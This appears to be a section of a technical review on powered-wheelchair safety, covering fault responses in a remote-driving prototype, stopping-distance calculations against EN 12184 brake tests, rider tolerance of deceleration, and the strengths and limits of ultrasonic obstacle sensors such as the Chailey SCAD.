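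The table gives the planned response to each fault that Chandra and colleagues considered.

| Fault | How the design should detect it | Planned response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fails | Images are out of date | Front camera: remote driving stops. Other cameras: alert | Specified |
| Laser rangefinder fails | Scans are out of date | Remote driving stops; the driver keeps the joystick | Specified |
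| Inertial sensor fails | Gap of more than 500 ms | Tip warnings stop; the remote operator gets an alert | Fault occurred; response untested |
| Link fails or commands are old | Sequence numbers, heartbeat timeout | Neutral at 500 ms, brake at 1,500 ms | Specified |
| Main computer crashes or hangs | Five missed heartbeats | Motors off, brake on | Specified |
| Safety processor crashes or loses power | External watchdog, still to be added | Motors lose power if the "motors on" signal drops | Design gap if the signal sticks on |
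| Joystick disconnects | Wiring and rest-position checks | Remote driving stops; alert | Specified |
| Less critical sensor sends too little data | Monitor compares data rate with a minimum | Lower speed limit; full stop if a second sensor fails | Specified, not built |
| Motor surge disturbs the power supply | No detector; separate supplies prevent the disturbance | Computers keep running | Specified, not built |
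| Someone presses the emergency stop | Direct signal to the safety processor | Motor command held at zero | Button input exists; independent power cut does not |

Chandra and colleagues have not tested any of the automatic responses by causing the fault. The table is a good checklist for another designer, but it gives no evidence that the chair would stop. The motors on the small chassis run at 12 volts and 2 amps (24 watts), while a full-size chair may use 24-volt, 15-amp motors (360 watts), so the prototype can't show how a 150 kg chair would brake. No disabled people have taken part in formal trials of the prototype.

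The only fault that occurred was the loose wire on the inertial sensor, which let through only 41 of 100 expected samples. Over the same interval, the logger recorded 115 scans from the rangefinder and the expected images from the cameras, so losing one sensor did not stop the others. But the sensors share a power supply and a main computer, and a failure of either could stop them all. The longest gap between the inertial sensor's samples was about four times the planned 500 ms limit, so the check would have caught it if it had been running. In the other runs, however, gaps were as long as 620 ms, so the same limit might also have raised an alarm about a healthy sensor.

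### When standing still is the danger

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption behind factory safety, that a machine without power is harmless, is false for walking robots. A walking robot falls over if somebody cuts its power, so its safe state is to stand and keep balancing.

The iBOT wheelchair can rise onto two wheels and balance there, which brings a seated driver up to eye level with people standing nearby. Its manufacturer, Mobius Mobility, explains in *how the ibot pmd uses gyroscopes in balance mode* (2026) that the base keeps balancing if it loses contact with the driver's controls. A button then lights up, and pressing it lowers the chair onto four wheels. When the battery is too low to continue, the chair lowers itself. The manufacturer warns that automatic transitions can be jarring and that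 people who could not cope with a quick one should not use balance mode.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2003) describes a trial of an early iBOT with 20 users. The software logged five controller failures, and the chair fell during two of them. The FDA noted that the user's medical condition may have contributed, and it attributed the trial's falls to misjudgment by the users, not to malfunctions. It still called the automatic responses potentially harmful. It also listed severe osteoporosis as a reason not to use the chair, since the jarring could cause a fracture, so a movement that is safe for one user may injure another.

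An ordinary powered wheelchair stays upright when it stops, but it may stop in a dangerous place. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R18V0127* describes an accident in Chilliwack, British Columbia, in May 2018. The rear casters of a powered wheelchair dropped into the gap beside a rail 38 seconds before a train struck the chair at 47 mph. The warning lights began to flash 36 seconds before the impact. Two motorists ran to help and lifted the casters out of the gap but could not move the chair, which weighed about 100 kg without its driver. The driver died, and one motorist suffered serious injuries.

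The chair's electronics had not stopped it, and video showed it responding properly to the joystick just before the accident. But an unwanted electronic stop on the rails would leave the driver stuck in much the same way. The investigators note that the drive wheels of such chairs resist turning unless the driver uses the joystick, which may be why lifting the casters was not enough. A chair that had stopped itself would have to restart and clear the track within those 36 seconds.

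Some drivers can do nothing for themselves once the chair stops. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R16M0026* describes a collision between a train and a powered wheelchair in Moncton, New Brunswick, at 1:43 a.m. in July 2016. The driver, who had severe cerebral palsy and very limited movement in all four limbs, travelled independently using a left-hand joystick. A rear wheel and the front casters were in the stones beside the crossing. The train crew could make out the chair's outline only 11 seconds before the collision, and the train took another 71 seconds to stop. A design that relies on the driver to reach a reset button or on a passer-by to help would have failed here.

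AVD's drive spends one second in neutral before the brake engages. During that second, the design calls for a command of zero speed, which a normal wheelchair controller should turn into active slowing. If the motors turned freely instead, a chair going down a 6° ramp, the usual gradient for ISO's fault tests, would gain about 9.81 × sin 6° ≈ 1.0 m/s, ignoring friction. A chair that was doing 2 km/h would reach nearly 6 km/h. Releasing the brakes by hand on the same ramp is also dangerous, because only the helper then holds the chair. A 150 kg chair with an 80 kg driver pulls downhill with a force of 230 × 9.81 × sin 6° ≈ 236 newtons, about the weight of a 24 kg load.

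An evacuation combines several of these hazards. In a crowded corridor, a chair that halts for anything within 50 cm may not move with the other people. To push it, a helper must first find the brake release, perhaps in smoke, and the chair then has no working brakes on the way out.

### Stop, slow down or hand back control

Other fields define safety after a fault more loosely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) borrows the "minimum risk condition" from car safety, which is a state whose remaining risk is limited and acceptable, such as a self-driving car parked at the roadside. *ARC-2* (2026), which covers AI governance, treats stopping as a risk decision like any other and lists slowing down and handing control to a human operator among the alternatives.

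Suppose the rangefinder fails when a chair is halfway across a 7 m road. If the chair stops, the driver sits in traffic for the 30 seconds it takes to restart. If it keeps moving, it covers the remaining 3.5 m in 6.3 seconds at 2 km/h or 2.1 seconds at 6 km/h. It has no obstacle sensing during that time, but the driver can probably see the far curb.

A full stop relies least on the rest of the system. It is the right response when a motor output sticks on, because speed limits and joystick commands may then not work. Stopping also carries little risk on a level floor at home, where the driver can wait for help. But if a sensor fails while the chair is in a road, stopping may be more dangerous than the failure itself.

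Limiting the chair's speed lets the driver keep moving and makes a collision milder. At 2 km/h the chair and driver have about 36 joules of kinetic energy, a ninth of what they have at 6 km/h. But crossing the road takes three times as long, and driving off the top of a staircase at 2 km/h can still kill. A lower speed limit is therefore a better response to a weakened obstacle sensor than to a loss of drop-off sensing.

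Handing control back to the driver helps because the driver can tell a rail crossing from a hallway even if the chair's software cannot. AVD does this when its rangefinder fails, stopping remote driving but leaving the joystick working. However, Chandra and colleagues designed AVD partly for people who cannot use a joystick, and for them this has the same effect as stopping the chair.

Handing control to a remote operator adds delay. In AVD, video took about 400 to 600 ms to reach the operator, and commands took another 200 to 350 ms to reach the chair. During these delays the chair would travel 0.33 to 0.53 m at 2 km/h and 1.0 to 1.6 m at 6 km/h, not counting the operator's reaction time. *Physical AI* notes that a robot needs a safe waiting behaviour if help takes longer to arrive than its safety margin allows. A wheelchair on an open road may have no safe way to wait.

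The chair's response should depend mostly on which part has failed. If the chair can no longer control its motors, it should stop wherever it is. If it has lost only a sensor, it can still work as an ordinary powered wheelchair, so a driver who can manage one should keep control and get a clear signal that the assistance is off. Clinicians approve some drivers only because the chair has sensors. For these drivers, crawling to the nearest safe place under their own command, with a remote helper watching, is probably better than stopping immediately in the road. AVD's planned low-speed mode comes closest to this, but it applies to the loss of a less critical sensor, and Chandra and colleagues have not yet chosen its speed limit or built it.

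## Calculating how far ahead the chair must see

A chair whose parts all work can still hit a wall if it detects the wall too late. The distance it needs is the ground it covers before the brakes act, plus the ground it covers while braking, plus a margin:

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t the total delay in seconds, a the deceleration in m/s² and m the margin in metres. The braking term is v²/(2a) because a chair that slows at a constant rate takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed over that time.

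### A worked example

The delay t is the total time the sensor takes to measure the obstacle, the computer to recognise it and decide to stop, the controller to change the motor current, and the motors or brakes to respond. If sensing and computing take 0.1 s each, and the controller and brakes take 0.05 s each, t is 0.3 s. The sensing figure is realistic for a rotating laser scanner like the one on AVD, which takes about 93 ms per turn, so an obstacle that appears just behind the beam can go undetected for almost that long.

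If the chair starts braking after a 0.3 s delay and slows at 1.5 m/s², then at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) it travels 0.50 m during the delay and 0.93 m while braking, or about 1.4 m in all. At 10 km/h (2.78 m/s) it travels 0.83 m during the delay and 2.57 m while braking, or about 3.4 m. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during the delay grows only in proportion to it, so the delay accounts for a larger share of the total at low speed.

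Driving down a ramp lengthens the stopping distance. On a 6° descent, gravity pulls the chair forward at about 1.03 m/s². With the same braking force as on level ground, the chair slows at only 0.47 m/s² and takes about 3.4 m to stop from 6 km/h. On a 9° descent it would never stop, because the pull of gravity would exceed the braking force.

A chair that only warns its driver has to detect obstacles from farther away, because the driver's reaction time adds to the delay. If the driver needs one second to let go of the joystick, the required detection distance at 6 km/h on level ground rises from 1.4 m to 3.1 m.

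These figures leave out the margin, which covers the sensor's measuring error and any part of the chair that sticks out ahead of the sensor. With a sensor on the armrest, footrests 0.4 m farther forward and an error of 0.1 m, the margin is 0.5 m and the chair must see 1.9 m ahead at 6 km/h. The overhang can change from day to day. A test laboratory measured Sunrise Medical's Q700 M HD at 1.07 m to 1.19 m long, depending on how the footrests are set, and a motor moves its leg rest. The software therefore needs either the leg rest's position or a margin that fits the longest setting. For a drop-off, the relevant point is where the front wheels touch the ground, since footrests can hang over an edge without harm.

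### What measured stops add

Published brake test results can replace the assumed deceleration. The test method is ISO 7176-3 (*Wheelchairs*, 2012), which ISO confirmed in October 2023. A tester drives the loaded chair at full speed, commands zero speed, usually by releasing the joystick, and measures the distance the chair takes to stop. The result is the mean of three runs. The tester repeats this in reverse and on descents of 3°, 6° and 10°, unless the manufacturer sets a lower limit. The tester then also stops the chair by commanding full speed in the opposite direction and by using the emergency method in the manual.

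The measured stopping distance includes the lag of the controller and the brakes because the measurement starts when the tester operates the control. It does not include the 0.2 s of sensing and computing, so a designer can add the distance the chair covers in that time instead of using the full 0.3 s.

The European standard for powered wheelchairs, EN 12184, limits the stopping distance in this test. TÜV SÜD's *Test report for Electrically powered wheelchairs, scooters and their chargers* (2022) gives the limits from the 2014 edition. The table compares them with the formula's results for level ground, with no margin added.

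| Speed | Formula (0.3 s, 1.5 m/s²) | Longest stop EN 12184:2014 allows | Average deceleration this implies | Allowed stop plus 0.2 s of sensing and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h | 0.7 m | 0.6 m | 1.0 m/s² | 0.8 m |
| 6 km/h | 1.4 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s² | 1.3 m |
| 8 km/h | 2.3 m | 1.5 m | 1.6 m/s² | 1.9 m |
| 10 km/h | 3.4 m | 2.1 m | 1.8 m/s² | 2.7 m |
| 15 km/h | 7.0 m | 4.5 m | 1.9 m/s² | 5.3 m |

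A chair that only just passes brakes slightly more gently than the assumed 1.5 m/s² at 4 km/h and clearly harder from 8 km/h upward. At 10 km/h, it therefore needs to see 2.7 m ahead instead of 3.4 m, provided the automatic stop brakes as hard as releasing the joystick does.

The Q700 M HD has a top speed of 8 km/h, and TÜV SÜD measured a stopping distance of 0.98 m on level ground, below the 1.5 m limit. That corresponds to an average deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², so with 0.2 s for sensing and computing, the chair would have to detect an obstacle 1.4 m away. In reverse, which is usually slower, it stopped in 0.19 m, so a rear sensor could have a much shorter range.

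The slope calculation can be checked against measurements in the same report. With the braking force unchanged, a chair that stops in 0.98 m on the level should need 1.23 m on a 3° descent and 1.65 m on a 6° descent. The measured distances were 1.21 m and 1.51 m, so the simple formula is close for this chair and errs on the safe side. The 6° descent lengthened the Q700's stopping distance by 54%, whereas the braking distance of the chair in the worked example tripled. The Q700 brakes harder, so gravity offsets a smaller share of its braking force.

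SGS's *TEST REPORT EN 12184 Electrically powered wheelchairs, scooters and their chargers* (2024) reproduces the requirements of the 2022 edition of EN 12184, which limits stopping distance on level ground but only requires the chair to stop on the test slope. The manual must warn that stopping on slopes can take significantly longer. A driver can act on that warning, but the software needs stopping distances, so the maker of a smart wheelchair has to measure them downhill and store them.

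Test results also come from good conditions, with a specified surface friction, warm brakes and a room between 10 °C and 30 °C. Wet leaves or a cold morning could lengthen the stop. The fastest chairs may have no such result because, according to Standards Norway's *NS-EN 12184:2022* (2022), the European standard now covers chairs up to 20 km/h, while ISO 7176-3 ends at 15 km/h. At 20 km/h the formula gives 12 m.

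### Checking the 50 cm stop zone

AVD, the remotely driven prototype, is meant to stop for anything within 0.50 m of its scanner. If it brakes at the same 1.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, it travels 0.2v + v²/3 metres before stopping from a speed of v m/s. This distance reaches 0.50 m at v = 0.96 m/s, so the zone is long enough only up to about 3.5 km/h.

A delay of 0.2 s leaves little margin, because one turn of the scanner and the wait for the next 100 ms message to the safety processor could take 0.19 s before the motors receive any command. With a delay of 0.3 s, the limit drops to 3.1 km/h. If the footrests reach 0.3 m beyond the scanner, only 0.2 m of the zone is usable, and the limit drops to 1.9 km/h even with a 0.2 s delay.

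At 2 km/h, the upper end of AVD's intended range, the chair would need 0.21 m on the level and 0.44 m on a 6° descent. The zone therefore suits the intended speed as long as the scanner sits near the front of the chair. It would not suit an ordinary powered wheelchair at its usual speed, so any design that reuses the zone's size also needs the speed limit. The zone is also long enough only because the stop is automatic. A remote operator with a one-second reaction time would need about 1.0 to 1.2 m at 2 km/h, including the video and command delays.

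### A person walking toward the chair

The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. The chair takes t + v/a to stop, and someone walking toward it at speed w covers w × (t + v/a) in that time, so the chair must detect them that much farther away.

At 6 km/h, the chair takes 0.3 + 1.11 = 1.41 s to stop. A person walking toward it at 1.3 m/s covers 1.8 m in that time, so the chair must see 3.3 m ahead instead of 1.4 m. At 10 km/h, the required distance grows from 3.4 m to 6.2 m. At 2 km/h, AVD would need to see 0.95 m ahead, nearly twice the length of its stop zone.

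These distances would ensure that the chair has stopped by the time it meets the pedestrian. Most people see a wheelchair coming and step aside, and walking into a stopped chair does less harm than being hit by a moving one. But a small child, a blind person or somebody looking at a phone may not step aside. Reserving 6 m for every pedestrian would make the chair useless on a busy pavement. The chair can instead estimate how fast something is closing from successive distance readings, and begin to slow early if that exceeds its own speed.

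### Why braking harder is not a free remedy

Doubling the deceleration halves the braking distance, so harder braking can reduce the need for a better sensor. But when the chair slows, the driver's upper body keeps moving forward until muscles, a strap or the angle of the backrest hold it. People with a high spinal cord injury or muscular dystrophy often lack the trunk strength to stop this movement. They can fold forward over their knees, slide off the cushion, or lose their grip on the joystick or push it by accident.

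A rough model treats the upper body as a rigid block hinged at the hips and resting against the backrest, with no muscle force and no chest strap. The block stays in place during braking only if the backrest leans back by an angle whose tangent is at least a/g, where a is the deceleration and g is 9.81 m/s². That angle is about 3° at 0.5 m/s², 9° at 1.5 m/s² and 14° at the Q700's average of 2.5 m/s². Peak deceleration is higher than the average, so the backrest would have to lean back further than 14°.

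On a 6° descent, a chair that normally brakes at 1.5 m/s² on level ground needs 1.5 + 1.03 ≈ 2.5 m/s² of braking to stop in the same distance. The driver, tilted toward the footrests by the slope, is pushed forward as hard as in a 2.5 m/s² stop on level ground.

People accept only gentler braking still. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user*, had 20 people ride an autonomous wheelchair along a corridor and rate five rates of braking. Stops at 0.4 and 0.6 m/s² scored best. The average safety rating was 5.95 out of 7 at 0.4 m/s² and 3.90 at 0.8 m/s². Eleven riders picked 1.0 m/s² as the worst setting, and four picked 0.2 m/s², the gentlest. All the riders were able-bodied and in their twenties, so the study provides little evidence of how much braking a driver with poor trunk control can take. The safe limit for such a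 driver may well be lower than the rates these riders preferred.

Braking at 0.5 m/s² from 6 km/h would take 3.3 m including the delay. It would also break the EN 12184 limit, which at that speed implies at least 1.4 m/s². A chair therefore needs both a gentle stop for a wall it detects from far away and a hard stop for something that appears close by, such as a person stepping out of a doorway.

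The hard stop needs its own upper limit on deceleration, and the standards offer little help in choosing one. The EN 12184 table limits how long a stop may be but not how abrupt. The introduction to ISO 7176-6, the test of speed and acceleration, listed deceleration as a factor in choosing a chair for an individual (ISO, 2001), but the 2018 edition removed the requirements on acceleration, deceleration and speed on ramps (ISO, 2018). That leaves the choice to the maker and the clinician who sets up the chair. They could start with a low limit, watch the driver during test stops and raise it only while the driver stays upright. In Cooper's dummy tests, falls were most common without a belt and legrests, which suggests fitting both before raising the limit.

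### Setting the speed by the sensor's range

If the braking is limited by the driver's body and the delay by the electronics, speed is what remains to adjust. Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed at which the chair can still stop in time:

v = √(a²t² + 2a(R − m)) − a·t

R is the distance at which the sensor reliably detects an obstacle, and R − m is the usable range after subtracting the margin m. The limits below assume a 0.3 s delay.

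| Usable range | Firm stop, level (1.5 m/s²) | Gentle stop, level (0.5 m/s²) | Firm stop, 6° descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 3.1 km/h | 2.1 km/h | 2.0 km/h |
| 1 m | 4.8 km/h | 3.1 km/h | 3.0 km/h |
| 2 m | 7.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.5 km/h |
| 3 m | 9.3 km/h | 5.7 km/h | 5.6 km/h |
| 4 m | 11.0 km/h | 6.7 km/h | 6.5 km/h |

A chair with 2 m of usable range can drive at 7 km/h on level ground but should slow to 4.5 km/h on a 6° ramp. It can measure the slope with an inertial sensor and lower its speed limit automatically.

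R in this formula is the distance at which the chair can reliably detect an obstacle, not the range on the sensor's data sheet. AVD's scanner has a nominal range of 8 m, but it takes only about 43 readings across the 60° ahead of the chair. Neighbouring readings are 3 cm apart at 1.4 m and 8 cm apart at 3.4 m, so a thin table leg could fall between them at the longer distance. Chandra and colleagues placed their test objects no more than about 1 m away, which is enough evidence for a chair moving at 2 km/h but not for a fast one.

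A long stop zone also makes the chair hard to use indoors if its length is fixed. In the same tests, Chandra and colleagues checked for any three readings within 1.10 m ahead, and the check was positive in all 147 scans with no test object because walls and furniture were that close. A chair that always stopped for anything within 3.4 m could hardly move around a bedroom. The zone should therefore shrink as the chair slows down, which means capping the speed according to the free distance ahead. The chair then slows steadily as it nears a wall and can still creep through a small room.

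The free distance ends where the sensor's view ends, even if nothing is there. A chair 1 m from a blind corner should travel no faster than 4.8 km/h, since somebody may be standing just around the corner.

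## Detecting obstacles with ultrasound

A chair's highest safe speed depends on how far away its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. Ultrasonic sensors are the cheapest common way to measure how far away an obstacle is. They work in the dark and can detect glass, but they miss some large obstacles, such as a smooth wall at a shallow angle to the chair's path.

### Timing an echo

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a burst of sound too high-pitched for people to hear and times the echo. Its main part is the transducer, a thin disc or membrane that vibrates when the electronics apply a voltage. An incoming echo also makes it vibrate, which produces a small voltage, so the same transducer can send and receive.

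*Effort Reduction and Collision Avoidance for Powered Wheelchairs; SCAD Assistive Mobility System* (Langner, 2012) describes a device that Langner built for young wheelchair drivers. Its transducer comes from a Polaroid system for focusing cameras. The electronics send it 16 pulses at about 50 kHz, which takes 0.3 ms, and start a timer. They ignore its output for 1 ms while it is still vibrating from the burst. Then they amplify whatever it picks up, raising the amplification over time because echoes from farther away are weaker. The timer stops when the signal crosses a set threshold.

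The sound travels to the obstacle and back, so the distance is d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of sound and t is the measured time until the echo returns. At 20 °C sound travels at 343 m/s, so the echo from a wall 1 m away returns after 5.8 ms.

Sound travels more slowly in cold air, at about 331 m/s at 0 °C. A sensor calibrated at 20 °C overestimates distances by about 3.6% at that temperature, so it reads a wall 2.00 m away as 2.07 m, and the chair starts braking 7 cm late. A thermometer can correct this, or the software can always assume a cold day, so that the chair brakes early in warmer air. Langner considered temperature too minor to correct for at his range of about 1 m. He also used a travel time of 3.33 ms per metre, which implies a speed of only 300 m/s. A timer set for 1 m at that speed would reach 1.14 m at 20 °C, so the chair would react early.

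The sensor is cheap because it needs little more than a transducer, an amplifier and a timer. It emits its own signal, so it works in the dark, and hard surfaces reflect sound whatever their colour or transparency. A camera can miss a glass door, but the door returns a strong echo to an ultrasonic sensor facing it squarely. Langner also tried infrared sensors, which detected white objects at a greater distance than dark ones.

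### Why echoes go missing or mislead

The 1 ms of ringing creates a blind zone. Sound travels 0.34 m in that time, so the echo from anything closer than 0.17 m returns before the ringing stops. Mounting the sensor at least 0.17 m behind the front of the chair, for instance under the footrests, keeps most obstacles out of the zone. A bag hanging 10 cm in front of the sensor may still make it show a clear path, because the ringing hides the bag's echo and the bag blocks the sound from everything behind it.

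An ultrasonic beam is too wide to place an obstacle precisely. Langner's transducer sent most of its sound into a 15° cone, which is 0.26 m across at 1 m and 0.53 m across at 2 m. The echo gives an object's distance but not its position within the cone. Yulianto, Salwa and colleagues (2024), in *Wheelchair safety system using fuzzy logic controller to avoid obstruction*, chose a sensor with a wider beam to reduce blind spots. It detected a 5 cm wide brick up to 30° to either side at 1 m. A beam that wide covers roughly a metre at that distance, more than the width of many interior doorways, so a single sensor could register the two doorposts as a wall.

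The beam also spreads downward. If the sensor is 13 cm above the floor, the lower edge of a 15° cone meets the floor 1 m ahead, and rough ground can then return an echo. Langner pointed a transducer at various surfaces and tilted it until the echo became unreliable. This happened at 11° to 13° from the perpendicular on smooth lino, but at 33° to 38° on tarmac. A chair that drives normally over lino may therefore stop on a path because its sensor detects the surface.

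Smooth walls reflect sound as a mirror reflects light. At 50 kHz the wavelength is about 7 mm, so a plastered wall has no bumps big enough to scatter the sound back. Langner could detect such a wall only when the beam struck it within about 7° of the perpendicular. Glass was equally hard to detect, but brick and concrete could be detected at wider angles because they are rougher. A wall beside the chair's path can therefore reflect nearly all the sound away from the sensor. Children often drifted into walls at these low angles, and some who stopped for a wall straight ahead did not react to these gentler collisions.

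Clothing and other soft materials absorb part of the sound, and Langner found that some fabrics did not return enough of it for reliable detection. Suppose a coat returns a tenth of the energy that a hard object of the same size would. Because the echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of its distance, a sensor with a fixed threshold that detects the hard object up to 2 m away would detect the coat only up to 2 × 0.1^(1/4) ≈ 1.1 m away. The tenth is an assumed figure, and real fabrics will vary.

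Thin poles give weak echoes, but a round upright pole scatters sound in every horizontal direction, so some always returns to the sensor. Langner's sensor could detect an upright pencil at 1 to 2 m. Tilting the pencil slightly made it undetectable because the echo passed above or below the transducer. Sloping chair legs caused the same problem. Raising the sensitivity would help only a little and would cause more false detections. Langner set his device to detect a 6 mm wooden rod and ignore a 2 mm pin.

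### Firing several sensors without crosstalk

On a chair with several sensors, one sensor can pick up another's pulse and register it as its own echo, an error called crosstalk. Suppose sensor B fires, and sensor A fires 8 ms later. B's pulse bounces off a wall 2 m away and reaches A 11.7 ms after B fired, which is 3.7 ms after A fired. A then registers an obstacle at 0.63 m, and the chair stops unnecessarily. Sensors on another smart wheelchair nearby could cause the same error.

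Yulianto and colleagues may have had this problem. Their chair had a sensor on each side and was supposed to keep 40 cm from a wall. While it followed the right wall, the readings spiked, reaching 68 cm. The researchers attributed the spike to the other sensors but did not test that explanation.

A single sensor can also register a late echo from one pulse as an echo of the next. Langner's sensor sent a pulse every 33 ms, long enough for sound to reach an object 5.7 m away and return. An echo from something 6.2 m away would arrive after the next pulse and look like an obstacle at 0.5 m. Langner called these ghost echoes. They became more frequent when he sent pulses faster, and he reduced them by lowering the power of the transmitter, which was built to measure up to 10 m.

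The simplest way to prevent crosstalk is to fire the sensors in turn and wait long enough for each echo to return. With a range of 4 m, the sound travels up to 8 m out and back, which takes 23 ms at 343 m/s. Eight sensors need about 0.19 s for a full round, and a chair at 6 km/h moves 0.31 m in that time. The worked example for stopping distance included only 0.1 s for sensing, so firing the sensors in turn would add about 0.15 m to that distance.

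Firing two sensors at once, one at the front and one at the back, halves the round to 0.09 s and the distance the chair travels during it to 0.16 m. This works if neither sensor picks up the other's echoes, which is more likely outdoors than in a small tiled bathroom. Halving the range to 2 m shortens the round just as much, but it also lowers the highest speed from which the chair can stop before hitting an obstacle it detects. The chair can also fire its front sensors more often than the others while driving forward.

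### Number and placement

Covering the 180° ahead of a chair takes 12 fixed transducers with 15° beams, or fewer with wider beams. Yulianto and colleagues fitted four sensors, one each at the front, back, left and right. If each covers 60°, a 30° gap remains at each corner, where a turning chair is likely to hit a doorpost.

The height of the sensor also affects how many objects it detects. Langner pushed a wheelchair with a single transducer around the school and checked which objects it could detect. The transducer detected about 70% of them at the height of the wheelchair's tray and about 90% at footrest height, mainly because so many of the objects were on or near the floor. A low sensor misses tabletops, but other kinds of sensor can detect those.

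A low position also exposes the sensor to kicks, dirt and the chair's own parts. The front casters blocked the beam when they swivelled, so Langner moved the sensor forward, where it was easier to damage. Straps and shoelaces dangled in front of it. A protective mesh collected dirt and weakened the echoes, but thin metal bars worked better.

### Filtering, thresholds and blocked sensors

A single false echo could stop the chair, so software usually waits for several matching readings before stopping. The table assumes eight sensors firing in turn, a chair moving at 6 km/h and random false echoes in 1% of readings. The 1% figure is invented.

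| Readings needed for a stop | Average time between false stops | Longest delay before detection | Distance covered in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 seconds | 0.19 s | 0.31 m |
| Two in a row | 4 minutes | 0.37 s | 0.62 m |
| Three in a row | 6.5 hours | 0.56 s | 0.93 m |

Requiring three readings in a row makes the wheelchair far more pleasant to use but adds 0.62 m to the distance at which it must detect an obstacle. The requirement also makes weak targets easier to miss. If a sloping chair leg returns an echo half the time, the chance of three echoes in a row is one in eight.

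Ghost echoes are also less random than assumed in the table. A parked chair keeps facing the same walls, so it may get the same ghost from every pulse, and repeating the measurement then won't remove it. Varying the time between pulses helps, because the ghost's measured distance changes while a real obstacle's stays the same.

The echo threshold involves a similar trade-off. A low threshold makes the chair stop for noise, while a high one makes the sensor miss soft and thin objects. Langner found high-frequency sound in the noise of rattling coins, clashing cutlery, "s" sounds in speech and the chair's own gearboxes. The distance threshold is also hard to set, because a stop zone wider than a doorway keeps the chair from going through. Langner's later devices shortened the range for a set time when they detected objects on the far left and far right and nothing ahead. He also added an outer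 zone in which the chair only slowed down, so it could drive faster in open spaces.

A blocked sensor is hard to detect because it can give the same reading as open space. If mud stops the sound from leaving, no echo comes back, and the software may treat the next 4 m as clear. The electronics can check the transducer's ringing after each pulse. No ringing means the transducer is dead or a wire has broken, and unusual ringing suggests that something is pressing on the transducer. This check won't detect a bag hanging 10 cm away, but the software can look for one by comparing sensors over time. If one sensor gets no echo for a minute indoors while its neighbours get plenty, something is probably covering it, and the chair should warn the driver and limit its speed.

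### The rotating sensor at Chailey Heritage

Chailey Heritage is a school in southern England for children with complex physical disabilities. Some pupils who could not steer used wheelchairs that followed wires in the floor, but the chairs still ran into people and furniture. Langner first fitted bumpers that cut the motor power on contact, but by then the chair had already hit something. On larger chairs, the tray and footrests reached the obstacle before the bumper did.

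Langner then mounted one ultrasonic transducer on a stepper motor that turned it in exact steps of 15°. The motor paused at each step while the transducer sent a pulse and waited for the echo. This allowed a single small unit under the footrests to take the place of a row of fixed transducers. He called it the Scanning Collision Avoidance Device, or SCAD.

The first child to use it was a blind girl who followed the wires and drove with switches under her chin. The device chirped when it detected something, and she had to stop the chair herself. The sensor passed an object straight ahead twice per cycle and an object at the edge once, so she learned to tell them apart by whether she heard a double or a single chirp. Other children could not be relied on to stop when they heard a sound, so later versions blocked movement toward the obstacle or steered away from it.

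Slow scanning became a bigger problem once the device controlled the chair. The first version scanned 90°, too little to detect walls alongside. Scanning 120° allowed it to detect a smooth wall only if the chair approached at 30° or more, because at shallower angles no beam struck the wall squarely. Scanning 180° fixed that, but an obstacle at the edge could go undetected for 0.73 s, during which the front of a turning chair moved up to 31 cm. An obstacle straight ahead could go undetected for 0.4 s. In that time, a competent driver at 1.1 m/s covered 0.44 m of the device's range of about 1 m, while first-time drivers, who averaged 0.34 m/s, covered 0.14 m.

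Langner tried scanning only the side toward which the chair was turning. This cut the longest wait to 0.33 s but left the other side uncovered, and he abandoned it. Later he doubled the scanning speed by having the transducer take every other position on the way out and the remaining ones on the way back.

Langner began testing with children on a roadway of bright orange plastic cups in the school hall. The cups worked well because a round object returns an echo from any side. In doorways, the results depended on the driver. When Langner ran the chair through without a driver, with the forward control held on, most attempts succeeded. Children often hit the frame because they stopped halfway and turned before the back of the chair was through. He added infrared sensors at the sides and moved all testing with children to the places where they normally drove.

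The University of Portsmouth's *Improved Mobility and Quality of Life for Children with Disabilities* puts the cost of a SCAD at about £3,150 in 2008 and £2,350 in 2013, so a cheap transducer does not guarantee a cheap product. It also states that about 1,500 people benefited from the university's new wheelchair systems in those years, but that total also covers switches, guidance and other equipment, so it doesn't show how many children drove with a SCAD.

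### Later versions by Haddad and Sanders

Malik Haddad, David Sanders, Langner and others have since connected the device to modern computers. In *The Digital Scanning Collision Avoidance Device with Risk Assessment*, Haddad, Shamieh and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, to work out the distance and direction of each obstacle. Their program has a Stop mode, which blocks movement toward an obstacle, and an Avoid mode, which drives the other way. If there are obstacles on every side, Avoid mode reverses the chair for two seconds. At 0.34 m/s, this moves it 0.68 m into an area the sensor does not scan, where there could be a person or a step.

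The program assumes a speed of sound of 343 m/s at any temperature, so it would overestimate distances on a cold day. The transducer stops once in the middle of each 30° sector. If its beam is still 15° wide, half of each sector lies outside the main beam. The return sweep could have filled these gaps, but the program discards it because ghost echoes appeared in it. Haddad and colleagues tested both modes on a path marked with small plastic cones, and the chair avoided the cones.

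Haddad, Shamieh and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Scanning Collision Avoidance Device with Risk Assessment*, applied machine learning to the same scanner. They placed cones 15, 25, 35 and 45 cm away in each of six sectors and recorded 16,231 echo times. They trained four algorithms on 12,000 of these and tested them on the rest. The best algorithm identified the correct sector 99.9% of the time, compared with 65% for a neural network. The test echoes came from the same cones at the same distances as the training echoes, so the 99.9% mostly shows that the scanner gives repeatable readings and does not measure how many collisions the chair would avoid. The cones were also no more than 45 cm away. With the 0.3 s delay and 1.5 m/s² braking of the earlier example, a chair that first detects an obstacle at that distance can stop in time only below about 2.9 km/h.

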